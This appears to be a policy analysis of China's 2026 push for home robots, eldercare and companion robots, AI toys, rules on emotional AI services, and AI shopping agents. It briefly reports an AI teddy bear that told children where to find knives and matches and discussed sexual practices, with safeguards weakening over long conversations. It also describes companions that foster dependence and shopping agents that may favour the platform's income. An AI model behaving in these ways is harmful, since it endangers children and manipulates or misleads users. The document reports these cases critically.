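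Makers are still building small robots. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes one that is 88 centimetres tall, weighs 15 kilograms and fits in a backpack. A small robot costs less and does less damage when it falls, but it is too short to do anything useful at a kitchen worktop, which is usually about 85 centimetres high.

Subsidies make little difference except on the cheapest models. If Jiangsu's subsidy for robots with embodied intelligence covered these models, a buyer would get 15 percent off Bumi, but the 1,500-yuan cap would limit the discount to less than 4 percent on the R1 and 1.5 percent on the G1.

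Unitree warns investors in its prospectus that, outside particular uses, consumers do not yet have an essential need for general-purpose robots. Companies have to list risks in a prospectus, but one retailer's account is consistent with this warning. A chain of eight robot and AI stores in Beijing, run by Shoucheng Holdings, told Xinhua that companion products, entertainment devices and interactive robots did particularly well over the October holiday.

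### Why housework is harder than dancing

Twenty-five Unitree robots performed a martial arts show in early 2026, with somersaults and drunken boxing, and one of the company's full-size robots has run at 10 metres per second. This agility does not mean the robots can do household chores such as emptying a dishwasher.

Engineers can prepare a dance almost completely in advance. They choose the movements, and a simulated robot practises them through reinforcement learning, earning a higher score the more closely it matches them without falling. On stage, the robot mostly touches a flat, hard floor, which is easy to simulate. If a hand ends up two centimetres from its planned position, the audience will not notice.

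The same error matters a great deal when the robot reaches for a wine glass. It has to find a transparent object with its cameras, grip it firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and notice if it starts to slip. Clothes are harder to handle because a shirt has a different shape every time somebody drops it. Robot fingers also wear out, and Unitree lists the precision and durability of robot hands among the industry's unsolved problems.

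Homes also vary more than a stage, which looks the same at every performance. Each home has different cupboards, lighting and clutter, and furniture gets moved from day to day. A home robot needs a model that can apply what it learned in other kitchens to a new one.

Unitree calls the software that controls balance and movement the "cerebellum", and the software that interprets the surroundings and plans actions the "cerebrum". All its robots have a cerebellum. According to its May prospectus, Unitree had not yet put its own general cerebrum model into its products on a large scale, and such models were still in research and testing worldwide. The company hoped to raise 4.20 billion yuan and planned to spend 2.02 billion of it on developing them. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026) reports the same emphasis in the company's August investor presentation.

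The technology is progressing quickly. Many developers use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produce movements. According to Counterpoint, developers now combine these with "world models", which predict what will happen next, so that robots cope better with changes and learn tasks from fewer examples. Factory results such as those in Nanchang suggest that the approach works where the objects and layout stay much the same, but robots in homes have to handle more variety.

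A robot is also more likely to fail at a long chore, because each step is another chance for error. If making breakfast takes 20 steps, for example, a mistake in any one of them could spoil the result.

| Success rate per step | Breakfasts completed without help |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A robot that succeeds 98 times out of 100 at picking things up would look excellent in a video but still fail at one breakfast in three, because making breakfast involves many pickups. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again can do much better than the table suggests, unless the mistake can't be undone, such as dropping eggs.

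#### Safety, batteries and people at a distance

Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto a toddler. A wheeled base largely avoids this problem. It cannot handle stairs or high thresholds, but for most flats that seems a good trade. The arms remain a risk on both designs, since an arm strong enough to lift a pan of water can also hurt somebody.

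Interact Analysis names the lack of clear safety standards and rules as an obstacle to wider use. An international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, has existed since 2014, but it was not written for cheap humanoids that use an AI model to improvise. ISO experts have also worked on rules for robots that must balance actively, but those rules are for industrial sites. China's industry ministry now has a standards committee for humanoid robots, in which Unitree and more than 70 other companies and institutes take part. Until a test covers a robot falling near a child, shops can tell parents little about that risk beyond the robot's small size.

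Short battery life matters less in a home than in a factory, because a robot that works for an hour and then charges for two could still do most of a day's chores while its owners are out, as robot vacuum cleaners do. AgiBot's X2 works more than ten hours a day in shops, presumably with charging breaks or spare batteries. Unitree cautions that nobody has yet tested endurance and durability on a large scale. A robot that needs a new battery or new hands every year could be expensive to keep.

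When the software fails, a person can take over through the robot's cameras and controls. Interact Analysis expects remote operators to remain necessary for complex or dangerous tasks in the near term. The Norwegian-American company 1X built this into its home robot NEO, announced in October 2025. Owners could book a company employee to guide the robot through chores it had not learned. The recordings then help to train the model, and this is one of the few ways to collect data on real housework. But it also lets a stranger see inside the owner's home. If each robot needs its own operator, the household is in effect hiring a remote cleaner who works less deftly than one in person. The economics improve only when one operator can supervise many robots.

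### Home trials in 2026

The most ambitious Chinese home trial, by the Wuhan company GigaAI, uses a wheeled robot called the SeeLight S1. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which the robot, on request, fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in just under eight minutes. It also cleared the table and loaded a dishwasher, while a second robot dealt with clothes.

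The demonstration took place in a model apartment of about 150 square metres, so the company could have arranged the rooms and rehearsed in them. Eight minutes is slow for reheated chicken, but speed matters less for chores such as washing dishes, which the robot can do while its owner is asleep or at work. Buyers need to know how often the robot can finish making breakfast without anyone stepping in, and one successful demonstration can't show that.

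Shen and Du write that the first 100 robots had already entered household testing. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), published a day later, says GigaAI planned to send 100 robots to ordinary households, free of charge, from the third quarter of the year. The second account is more cautious and fits better with a demonstration in a model apartment. Trials in ordinary homes would be a much stronger test than that demonstration, particularly if GigaAI published the failures and the hours of remote help, but because they are free, they would not show what anyone is willing to pay.

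A photograph in Global Times' *China unveils action plan to boost smart home consumption with age-friendly products* (2026) shows a humanoid robot folding bed linen in a mock bedroom at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. Most robots could not fold cloth a few years ago, so this is progress on one of the hardest chores. However, a mock bedroom lacks the disruptions of a real home, such as a pet on the bed.

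### Thirty times as many robots by 2030

In its July report on AI and consumption, CAICT repeated an IDC forecast that world shipments of humanoid robots will exceed 510,000 in 2030. IDC published it in April, in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), with a growth rate of nearly 95 percent a year. Starting from the 17,000 robots of 2025, shipments would have to rise thirtyfold in five years. The fifth root of 30 is about 1.97, so they would have to grow by 97 percent a year, or almost double every year:

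| Year | Shipments needed |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 17,000 |
| 2026 | 34,000 |
| 2027 | 66,000 |
| 2028 | 131,000 |
| 2029 | 258,000 |
| 2030 | 510,000 |

The industry is ahead of this path. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, and growth of 79 percent a year from that level would be enough to reach the end of the path. By October, IDC had raised its 2030 forecast to more than 750,000.

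Earlier forecasts were far too low. In July 2024 Omdia (2024) predicted that annual shipments would pass 10,000 by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. By Omdia's count, they passed 10,000 in 2025, and they will probably pass 38,000 in 2026. A thirtyfold rise is therefore conceivable, but forecasters who underestimated this boom could also fail to predict when it will end.

The forecast doesn't show how many robots consumers will buy. If laboratories, companies and governments buy all 50,000 robots in 2026 and increase their purchases by half every year, they will buy about 253,000 of the 510,000 robots forecast for 2030, leaving 257,000 for households. If those households are all Chinese, roughly one in 2,000 households in China will buy a robot that year. But if the institutions increase their purchases by 79 percent a year, they will buy all 510,000.

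A household might pay 40,000 yuan for a robot that lasts four years. If a cleaner charges 50 yuan an hour (this wage and the robot's lifespan are invented), the robot has to replace 200 hours of cleaning a year, or about four hours a week, to recover its price, before repairs and electricity. Four hours a week is not much housework for a family, and a reliable robot at that price would sell very well. Price is therefore a smaller obstacle than reliability, at least for households that already pay for help.

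China Electronics News expects home use to take off only after 2030. Interact Analysis says commercial use in general may reach a turning point after 2032, and it expects more than 700,000 robots a year to go into real-world applications by 2035. If they are right, the consumer market will arrive after the forecast period.

Even if Chinese households bought all 510,000 humanoid robots worldwide, it would hardly affect the spending problem that the June document addresses. At 50,000 yuan each, the robots would cost 25.5 billion yuan. A government guideline made public in August sets a target of about 60 trillion yuan in retail sales for 2030, according to Global Times. The robots would be about 0.04 percent of that.

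### Rental, robot shops and a warning about a bubble

A rental firm that bought a robot for 40,000 yuan and charged a hypothetical 1,000 yuan a day would earn back the purchase price after 40 rental days, not counting staff, transport and repairs. Rental also brings makers customers who would not buy a robot, such as companies planning an annual party. AgiBot has its own rental service, and Counterpoint says renting lowers the barrier for businesses.

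Renting robots for entertainment depends on novelty, and dancing robots attract less interest as they become common. Housework has to be done every day, so short rentals suit it poorly. A monthly contract might work better, because the maker would have to repair or replace a robot that stopped working, and customers could return one that wasn't useful. The share of customers who renewed would be better evidence of demand than the number of robots shipped.

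In October PrimeBOT opened its first robot shop, in Shanghai. Yongda Group, best known as a car dealer, runs it. Dealers like Yongda have showrooms, repair staff and experience of selling expensive machines on credit, which robot start-ups lack.

In November 2025 Li Chao, spokesperson for China's planning agency, the NDRC, said the country had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned that very similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research, and said new industries have always had to balance speed against the risk of a bubble. The NDRC co-signed the 17 measures in June 2026.

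The two positions are compatible because the ministries call for research on humanoid robots, not more factories to build them. Local governments may well respond only to the encouragement. China Electronics News, which is generally enthusiastic about the industry, also says that humanoid robots still lack a clear "killer application". Without one, manufacturers have little to compete on except price and how well their robots perform acrobatics.

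### Robots and electric cars

Supporters reply that people once said much the same about Chinese electric cars. China subsidised electric cars for more than a decade, tolerated many weak manufacturers, and ended up with some of the best and cheapest electric cars in the world. A commentary published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) applies the usual argument for early sales to robots, and adds that exports help Chinese makers grow.

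The growth forecast for robots does not rule out the comparison with electric vehicles. According to the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, sales of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles rose from about 17,600 in 2013 to 507,000 in 2016. That is nearly the thirtyfold rise that IDC forecast for robots, but over three years instead of five. Many of the early buyers were bus companies, taxi firms and public bodies, and institutions also buy most robots today.

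The policy support behind that growth was far stronger than the support for robots, though. In 2013 the central government paid up to 60,000 yuan towards a battery-electric car, and many cities added more. Some large cities also made it easier to get a licence plate for an electric car than for a petrol one. A Jiangsu household, by contrast, might get 1,500 yuan towards a robot. Generous subsidies also attracted abuse, and in 2016 the finance ministry exposed five vehicle makers that had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan.

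Costs are where the comparison should be strongest, and at first sight the figures are impressive. Unitree's average price for a humanoid robot fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 in 2025, according to eWeek, which credits the company's decision to make its own core parts. But Zheng reports that Unitree's gross margin on humanoid robots, the share of the price left after production costs, fell from 87.67 to 63.18 percent over the same period. Together these numbers give a rough production cost per robot:

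| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 593,400 yuan | 167,600 yuan | −72% |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 63.18% | |
| Implied production cost | 73,000 yuan | 62,000 yuan | −16% |

Most of the fall in price thus came from a smaller margin, and some of the modest fall in cost came from the mid-sized G1 replacing the full-size H1 as the main product. The starting price is also a weak baseline, because Unitree's humanoid revenue in 2023 was under 3 million yuan, which at that average price is five robots. Costs may still fall, but the best-known example of falling prices is not yet much evidence of the kind of learning that made batteries cheap. (Battery packs became 89 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2020, according to BloombergNEF, an energy research firm.) Buyers could still benefit from the remaining margin, because competition could force prices down a good deal further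 even without technical progress.

Humanoid robots differ from early electric cars most in what they can do. The first electric cars were expensive and had a short range, but they carried people to work, and every buyer knew what a car was for. Cheaper batteries removed the main objection. A humanoid robot at half the price still cannot do the laundry unsupervised. It most needs better software, and selling more robots improves the software only if they do work that resembles housework. Makers learn about motors, joints and falls from robots that dance at theme parks, but GigaAI could learn more about kitchens from the 100 robots it planned to lend to families than from thousands of dancing robots.

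Electric cars also show that an industry can succeed despite a bubble. Many Chinese electric car makers failed, and investors and local governments lost money, but drivers still got good cars. Robot buyers face an extra risk if the maker fails, because a robot may depend on its maker's servers for speech, software updates and remote help. A car from a bankrupt company usually still drives, but a robot could stop doing most of what its owner paid for.

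## Robots and AI companions for older people and children

Measure 2 of the June document directs new robots towards "the old and the young", a stock phrase in Chinese social policy. Both groups need care, which in most families comes from the working-age generation in between. A robot that helps a grandmother out of bed or keeps a six-year-old company is therefore partly a product for the adult child or parent who pays for it.

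The ministries plan more for older people than for children. Measure 5 deals only with older people, while measure 2 names no product made specifically for children. Demography helps to explain the imbalance. China had 323.38 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, or 23 percent of the population, according to *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*, an official bulletin from 民政部 and 全国老龄办. Caixin's *China’s Elderly Population Tops 323 Million as Aging Pressures Mount* (2026) reports that this is over 100 million more than a decade earlier. China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to Wang Pingping of the National Bureau of Statistics, so companies that make things for small children have a shrinking market. The state also pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, according to 环球网.

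### Too few carers

According to the bulletin, about 1.4 million people work in care for older people, roughly half of them in care homes. Estimates of how many older people need daily help range from 35 million to 44 million, or 25 to 32 for every worker. Relatives provide most of the remaining care.

A centre under the industry ministry puts the shortage at more than 5 million carers. Chen Kaiyan, secretary general of the China Association of Community Development, told China Electronics News, 中国电子报 (2026), that it was about 5.5 million, and put the ratio of supply to demand at nearly one to eight. That ratio seems to come from dividing 44 million people by the 5.5 million carers China lacks rather than by the carers it has, which gives a much worse ratio.

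Caixin's *Caregiver Shortage Looms Over China as Elderly Care Costs Set to Double* (2026) reports a projection that China will need more than 52 million caregivers by 2035. That total presumably includes unpaid relatives, because the study covers informal as well as formal care. 法治日报 (Legal Daily, 2026) reports just over 10,000 certified long-term carers, but the certificate is new and most people who do the work don't have it.

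Besides promoting robots, the government introduced a three-level national qualification for care workers in June 2026. *Skills system set for elderly care workers* (Wang, 2026) describes it as an attempt to make the job more professional. Chen said that many community day centres have all their equipment but cannot operate normally because they can't keep staff. A robot that needs a trained person beside it would not solve this staffing problem.

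### Four kinds of product

The table gives one kind of product per row. The dollar prices are roughly what the makers have charged abroad.

| Purpose | Example | Price | Usual buyer | How mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and personal care | Shenzhen Daai's care machine for disabled people | Not published; versatile nursing robots cost hundreds of thousands of yuan | Care homes | Single-task machines work; versatile ones are at an early stage |
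| Walking and rehabilitation | Hypershell's hip exoskeleton, designed for hikers | About 1,000 dollars | Users and families | On sale, for people who can already walk |
| Fall and health monitoring | Aqara's FP2 radar sensor | About 80 dollars | Families | On sale; useful only if somebody responds |
| Companionship | Huawei's Smart HanHan, a small talking toy | 399 yuan | Families | On sale; long-term effects uncertain |

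In measure 2 the ministries list emotional companionship first among the abilities they want to improve. Residents of Beijing care homes have other priorities. A 2025 survey by a Beijing research institute, which 环球网 reports, ranked their most urgent needs as using the toilet, bathing, eating, dressing and being moved, followed by managing chronic illness. (Care home residents at least have people around them. Chen thinks that those who live alone are most afraid of having an accident that nobody notices.)

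Personal care is also the hardest work to automate. A machine that lifts a person has to support the whole body without bruising thin skin and give way when it meets a stiff shoulder, an ability engineers call compliant control. Li Mengwei, who tests robots at the industry ministry's centre, said that robots still fall well short of what real care requires, both in compliant control and in recognising what a person intends to do. 环球网's *养老服务机器人如何走进千家万户?* (2026), which carries a CCTV report on the centre's research, describes more specialised machines for toileting and bathing in bed. One, from a nursing college in Yueyang, lets a paralysed patient start the cleaning cycle by blinking or turning their head.

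Helping someone walk is easier for a machine because the user does part of the work. A CCTV reporter tried a three-kilogram knee exoskeleton that senses the rhythm of the wearer's steps and adds force at the right moment. It can do this for up to six hours. Climbing stairs is harder, and Shanghai's science commission is funding a stair-climbing robot that will be in development until 2028. The robot is one of 15 projects sharing 33.98 million yuan under 上海市科委's *关于上海市2025年度科技产业高质量发展计划“养老科技支撑”项目立项的通知* (2025).

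Monitors range from wall sensors to clothing. At a Hangzhou robot competition in May, 乐 and 徐 (2026) watched a company manager throw himself to the ground in a vest that detected the fall within 0.15 seconds and inflated airbags around his upper body and hips. Robots already patrol wards at night in several hospitals, according to 徐雨阳 (2026). The maker of one says the robot's speech model is more than 99 percent accurate and can pick out a cry for help.

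Even a 1 percent error rate can produce a lot of false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a care home has 100 residents who each make five harmless movements a night that look a little like a fall, such as sitting down heavily. If 1 percent of these movements trigger the monitor, it raises five false alarms a night. If the residents have a total of 150 real falls a year, staff get about 12 false alarms for each real fall and may start to ignore the alarms. Chen adds that a fall detector loses half its value if it only sounds an alarm and nobody is responsible for responding.

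Companion products, which hold conversations and respond to feelings, are the cheapest and easiest to make because their mistakes usually do no physical harm. One on sale in Shanghai in October was a furry pet with a warm body and long-term memory, whose personality gradually adapts to its owner, according to China Daily. 环球网 reports that companion robots make up only about 6 percent of the world market for eldercare robots, compared with 60 percent for rehabilitation robots and 34 percent for nursing robots. The Chinese segment is growing quickly, though estimates range from the ministry centre's forecast of 42 percent a year to Chen's 120 percent.

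### Who can afford a care robot

Chen estimates that families and communities will pay a few hundred to a few thousand yuan. That is enough for a talking toy or a fall sensor but not for a nursing robot, and the usual trade-in subsidy of at most 1,500 yuan makes little difference.

Long-term care insurance, which pays for help with daily living, is the most promising source of money. According to the ageing bulletin, it paid out 18.6 billion yuan to 1.93 million people in 2025, or about 9,700 yuan each. A 300,000-yuan robot would cost as much as 31 years of one person's average benefits. If ten care-home residents shared the robot and it lasted five years, it would cost 6,000 yuan per resident per year, before repairs. This is probably why the ministry centre expects care homes to make up about half the market, communities 30 percent and private homes 20 percent.

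The insurance funds took in almost twice as much as they spent in 2025, so in principle they could pay for more equipment. But the government is extending the scheme to the whole country over three years, and money spent on robots can't be spent on carers' visits. No robot on the market could replace the visits that 环球网's *惠及超330万失能群众 长护险覆盖约3亿人* describes, in which an insured woman near Ningbo receives 25 hours of home care a month, including catheter changes.

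Shen Qi, a professor at Fudan University, recommends renting robots instead of selling them, with subsidies and local maintenance. Someone recovering from a stroke, for example, may need a walking aid for only four months. Renters can also return a robot they don't use. The ministry centre found that long-term use of some products is low because their makers worked harder on demonstrations than on daily use.

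Chinese sales of eldercare robots were about 9.1 billion yuan in 2025, or 28 yuan per older person. Chen blames the gap between enthusiasm and sales partly on each robot having a different buyer, operator and beneficiary. A robot soon goes out of use if it doesn't meet the local government's demand for a low price and correct paperwork, the carer's wish to save effort, and the older person's wish to feel safe.

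### The national pilot

Measure 5 calls for more work on a pilot that began before the June document. In May 2025 the industry and civil affairs ministries invited robot makers to form consortia with the organisations that would use their machines, such as care homes. The rules are in 工业和信息化部办公厅、民政部办公厅's *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知* (2025). The partners start from a problem that the users have, improve an existing product and then test it:

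| | Homes | Communities and care homes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum test sites | 200 households | 20 communities or 20 care homes |
| Minimum robots | 200 | 20 |
| Minimum test period | 6 months | 6 months |

The ministries suggest 28 uses, including turning bedridden people to prevent pressure sores and providing a companion that understands dialect, reads the newspaper aloud and sets up video calls with the user's children. Each consortium must provide safety staff and write a report every two months, and it can lose its place after an accident.

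The ministries chose 32 projects on 11 September 2025 (梁, 2025, *智慧养老新时代来临，养老机器人驶入快车道*) and gave them two years, so the final assessments are due after September 2027. The ministries do not seem to have published any results yet. At the minimum project sizes, the pilot would involve between 640 and 6,400 robots, depending on how many projects are for private homes.

Chen likes the pairing because it gives care homes a say while engineers are still designing the product. The test is less convincing. Applicants have to forecast a fault rate, which the ministries define as the share of robots that develop a fault during the trial, so a robot that breaks down once counts the same as one that breaks down every day. Applicants must also forecast user satisfaction and describe the situation before and after the robots arrive, but they don't need a comparison group. If falls decrease in homes with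 robots, the extra visits from project staff might be the reason.

Small trials can also easily miss rare accidents. If none occur in *n* independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the true risk at about 3/*n*. Six months without a serious injury in 200 households would still be compatible with a risk of 1.5 percent over that period, or 15,000 injuries if a million households bought the robot. With only 20 robots, the limit would be 15 percent.

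### What care robots did in Japan

Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade and offers better evidence. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston followed Japanese nursing homes over time and recorded which robots they used. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and kept them longer. They also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. In China, robots are supposed to make up for missing staff. These results suggest that robots do more to help care homes hire and keep workers than to replace them. But the homes chose whether to buy robots, so better management could explain some of the difference.

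James Wright, an anthropologist who spent months in a Japanese care home researching *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), saw robots add to the staff's workload. Staff soon stopped using a lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took time they would otherwise have spent with residents. Wright also cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions in which only about a tenth had introduced any care robot.

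The two findings are easier to reconcile if time and physical strain are considered separately. Suppose two carers need three minutes to lift a resident by hand, which is six minutes of work. One carer with a robot might need eight minutes to fetch it, fasten the straps and lift. The robot takes longer, but it spares both carers the strain of lifting and frees one of them for other work. A home that is losing staff to back injuries should buy the robot, but a home that is only short of time at breakfast may regret buying it.

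### Do companions reduce loneliness?

AI companions seem to reduce loneliness for a short time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that people felt less lonely after chatting with an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person and more than after watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use. The June measures are presumably meant to keep older people less lonely into the next year, and a week is too short to show whether companions can do that.

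In the largest controlled study of dependence so far, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users, which is slightly worrying for products that rely mostly on voice. The study cannot show that heavy use caused loneliness, since the researchers did not assign the amount of use and lonely people may chat more. It also had no group without a chatbot.

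Neither study was about older people in care. The best trials with that group used PARO, a Japanese robot seal that moves and makes noises but does not talk. In a trial with 40 participants at a New Zealand care home, Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) gave some residents two sessions a week with the seal for 12 weeks. Their loneliness fell compared with that of residents who did the usual activities. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, in which one group received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off. Over ten weeks, residents paid more attention to the working seal and talked to it more, but the groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation.

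So part of the benefit of a robot pet may come from having something soft to hold, which a cheap toy also provides. Companies could run the same test to show that the AI in a 399-yuan companion is worth paying for, with the AI switched off in half of the toys.

Wright's care home also used PARO, and one resident became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff then had to watch over the robot as well as the residents.

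### Talking toys

An AI toy is usually a soft toy with a microphone and a loudspeaker inside. The toy sends the child's words to a remote server, where a language model writes a reply. The model follows the maker's instructions, which might tell it to play a friendly bear who speaks simply. The server then turns the reply into speech. BubblePal, from the Chinese company Haivivi, puts the electronics in a ball that parents hang around the neck of a toy the child already has. It sells for about 149 dollars abroad.

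The main weakness of these toys is that companies mostly build them on models designed for adults. For its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. The safeguards worked less well in long conversations, and a child may talk to a toy all afternoon. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, then resumed sales after a safety review of about a week.

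Makers can also fail to keep the conversations private. In January 2026 Wired reported that two security researchers had been able to read more than 50,000 chats between children and toys from the company Bondu by logging in to its website with an ordinary Google account. Bondu quickly fixed the flaw. Remembering a child's fears and friends makes a toy more engaging, but it also makes a leak much worse.

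These cases show that shops were selling toys that had not passed tests a parent could have done at home. The sample is too small to establish how common the problems are, and testers go looking for failures.

### The rules on human-like interaction

China began to regulate such products on 15 July 2026, four weeks after it published the June document, when the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies released the measures on 10 April. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises most of them in English.

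The rules cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to keep up an emotional relationship. They exclude customer service, work assistants and study aids that do not involve such a relationship. A talking toy bear is therefore probably covered. A lifting robot is not, and a robot seal that only squeaks probably is not either, since it does not imitate a person. Toys that Chinese companies export are also not covered, because the rules apply only to services offered within China.

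| Users | Main duties of the company |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Make clear that the user is talking to an AI; give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use; let users leave easily; step in when someone seems suicidal or is losing a lot of money |
| Under 18 | Offer no virtual relatives or partners; provide a mode for minors with time limits; let parents block characters and limit spending |
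| Under 14 | Obtain a parent's consent as well |
| Older people | Give guidance on healthy use; display risks clearly; respond promptly to requests for help |

Under two articles on manipulation, companies may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or use psychological pressure to push them into unreasonable decisions. Companies also may not design a service with the aim of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or making them addicted.

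The duties towards older people are much vaguer than those towards children. A December 2025 draft would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, but the final text has no such ban, so a company may still sell a widow an AI version of her grandson. She might enjoy it, but it resembles a well-known fraud in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. Chinese police handled 6,847 cases of fraud connected with care for older people in 2025, according to the ageing bulletin.

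In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), 董 and 汪 criticise the rules for loose definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They would also consider a user's mental state. Under the present rules, a cheerful woman of 65 gets extra protection, but a severely depressed man of 40 does not, at least until he shows signs of a crisis.

The two-hour reminder is also easy to miss. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes, ten times a day, never hears it, and someone with dementia may forget it almost immediately. Fines are low, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. An order to suspend the service would hurt a company far more than a fine.

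### Comfort without dependence

On paper, the June document's call for better "emotional companionship" is compatible with the interim measures' limits on emotional manipulation. The Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry signed both texts. Article 6 of the interim measures encourages companies to offer human-like services for looking after children and keeping older people company. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, identifies emotional inducement as the main risk regulators want to control, which leaves plenty of room for ordinary comfort.

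In practice the two aims conflict, because the features that make a companion comforting, such as the Shanghai pet's memory and adapting personality, also make it hard to give up. If the maker closes its servers, the rules entitle the owner to a warning, but she still loses the memory and personality her pet had developed.

A maker that charges by the month, or sells other things through the companion, has a reason to keep the conversation going. One that sells a toy once for 399 yuan gains little if the owner talks to it for five hours instead of one, and has to pay for the extra computing. In its July report, CAICT writes with some enthusiasm that it expects people to form deep emotional ties with AI agents. It gives the example of a wristband that detects a stress hormone and automatically triggers a relaxation service. CAICT also wants to prohibit emotional manipulation and require an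 ethics review before companies launch high-risk services for vulnerable groups. The same technology could be used to offer a massage to someone who is stressed, which may be considerate, or to offer an expensive food supplement to a lonely man of 80 at the moment he feels worst, which is much harder to defend.

AI companions are better judged by how they affect the rest of a user's social life than by how fond the user is of them. A companion that sets up a call with a daughter, as the eldercare pilot suggests, easily passes this test, while one that sounds hurt when a child wants to go out and play fails it. Regulators could check this on a larger scale than any trial so far, because companies must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service.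 If companies also had to ask a sample of users how often they saw friends and family, the provincial authorities could begin to answer the question that Fang's four-week study left open.

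## AI in shops, services and deliveries

A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but barbers have to earn far more, because otherwise they would take different jobs. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how this problem makes services more expensive as the rest of the economy grows more productive. The same problem underlies Lin Jian's claim, which Lee and Bu relayed from CCTV, that AI can free services from high labour costs and low standardisation.

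The cost argument is that AI makes services cheaper to provide, which lowers prices and leads people to spend more. Suppose a restaurant serves 100 people a day at 100 yuan each, and ordering screens and a kitchen robot allow it to charge 90. If 105 people now come, it takes in 9,450 yuan, down from 10,000. It needs 112 customers to take in more than before. Lower prices therefore raise spending on a service only if customers respond strongly to them, although diners can spend what they save on something else.

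Standardisation affects customers' risk more than the price they pay. A traveller can't inspect a hotel's service before paying, and may stay at home rather than risk a bad stay. A machine that makes every cappuccino the same way reduces this kind of risk. Standardisation helps much less with services that people choose because of who provides them, such as a haircut from a favourite hairdresser.

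The annual report from Lin's institute, the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, puts a lack of good supply first among the service sector's problems (*中国服务消费发展报告（2025）*, 2026). Services have also been selling better than goods, so there are probably customers for cheaper and more reliable services.

### One purchase through Qwen

In January 2026, Alibaba connected its Qwen app to its shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay, and food delivery, travel and map services (新立场NewPosition, *千问Go*, 2026). A shopper can now ask the app for "a rice cooker for two people, under 300 yuan", then choose one, order it and pay without leaving the conversation.

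| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Works out what the shopper wants | It misunderstands, or learns the most the shopper would pay |
| Search | Looks through the connected shops | Cheaper shops elsewhere never appear |
| Ranking | Recommends a few products | The platform's income influences the choice |
| Order | Fills in the model, address and coupons | It orders the wrong size |
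| Payment | Has Alipay transfer the money | The wrong person gets paid, or the shopper never clearly agreed |
| After-sales | Asks for a refund or repair | It accepts a voucher that the shopper would have refused |

A normal Taobao page shows dozens of rice cookers, but a chat usually recommends only a few, so their order matters more. Alibaba has a conflict of interest because it runs the adviser, Qwen, and also earns money from the shops. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this affects Qwen's advice. China's 2018 E-Commerce Law requires platforms to label search results as advertisements if sellers have paid for their position. That rule is harder to apply to a paragraph explaining why one rice cooker suits a couple than to a list of results.

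Some of the advice also comes from sellers. Companies such as KFC and Luckin Coffee have been able to run their own agents inside Qwen since June, according to *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents* (Wu, 2026). *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the courier company SF Express joined in August with an agent that saves a customer's address and arranges a delivery from a plain request. These agents are convenient for customers who have already chosen a seller, but Luckin has no reason to have its agent recommend a cheaper café.

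### Consent and liability

Alipay launched payment inside AI conversations in September 2025. In *AI开始“摸钱包”了* (2026), a report for the newspaper IT Times, 贾天荣 contrasts it with ClawTip, which JD's technology arm released in March 2026. Alipay's version requires the user's confirmation before paying. With ClawTip, the user sets an allowance, and the agent asks for prices, decides and pays by itself within that limit. An allowance of 200 yuan limits the loss from a mistake to that amount, but the user consents only once, before knowing what the agent will buy.

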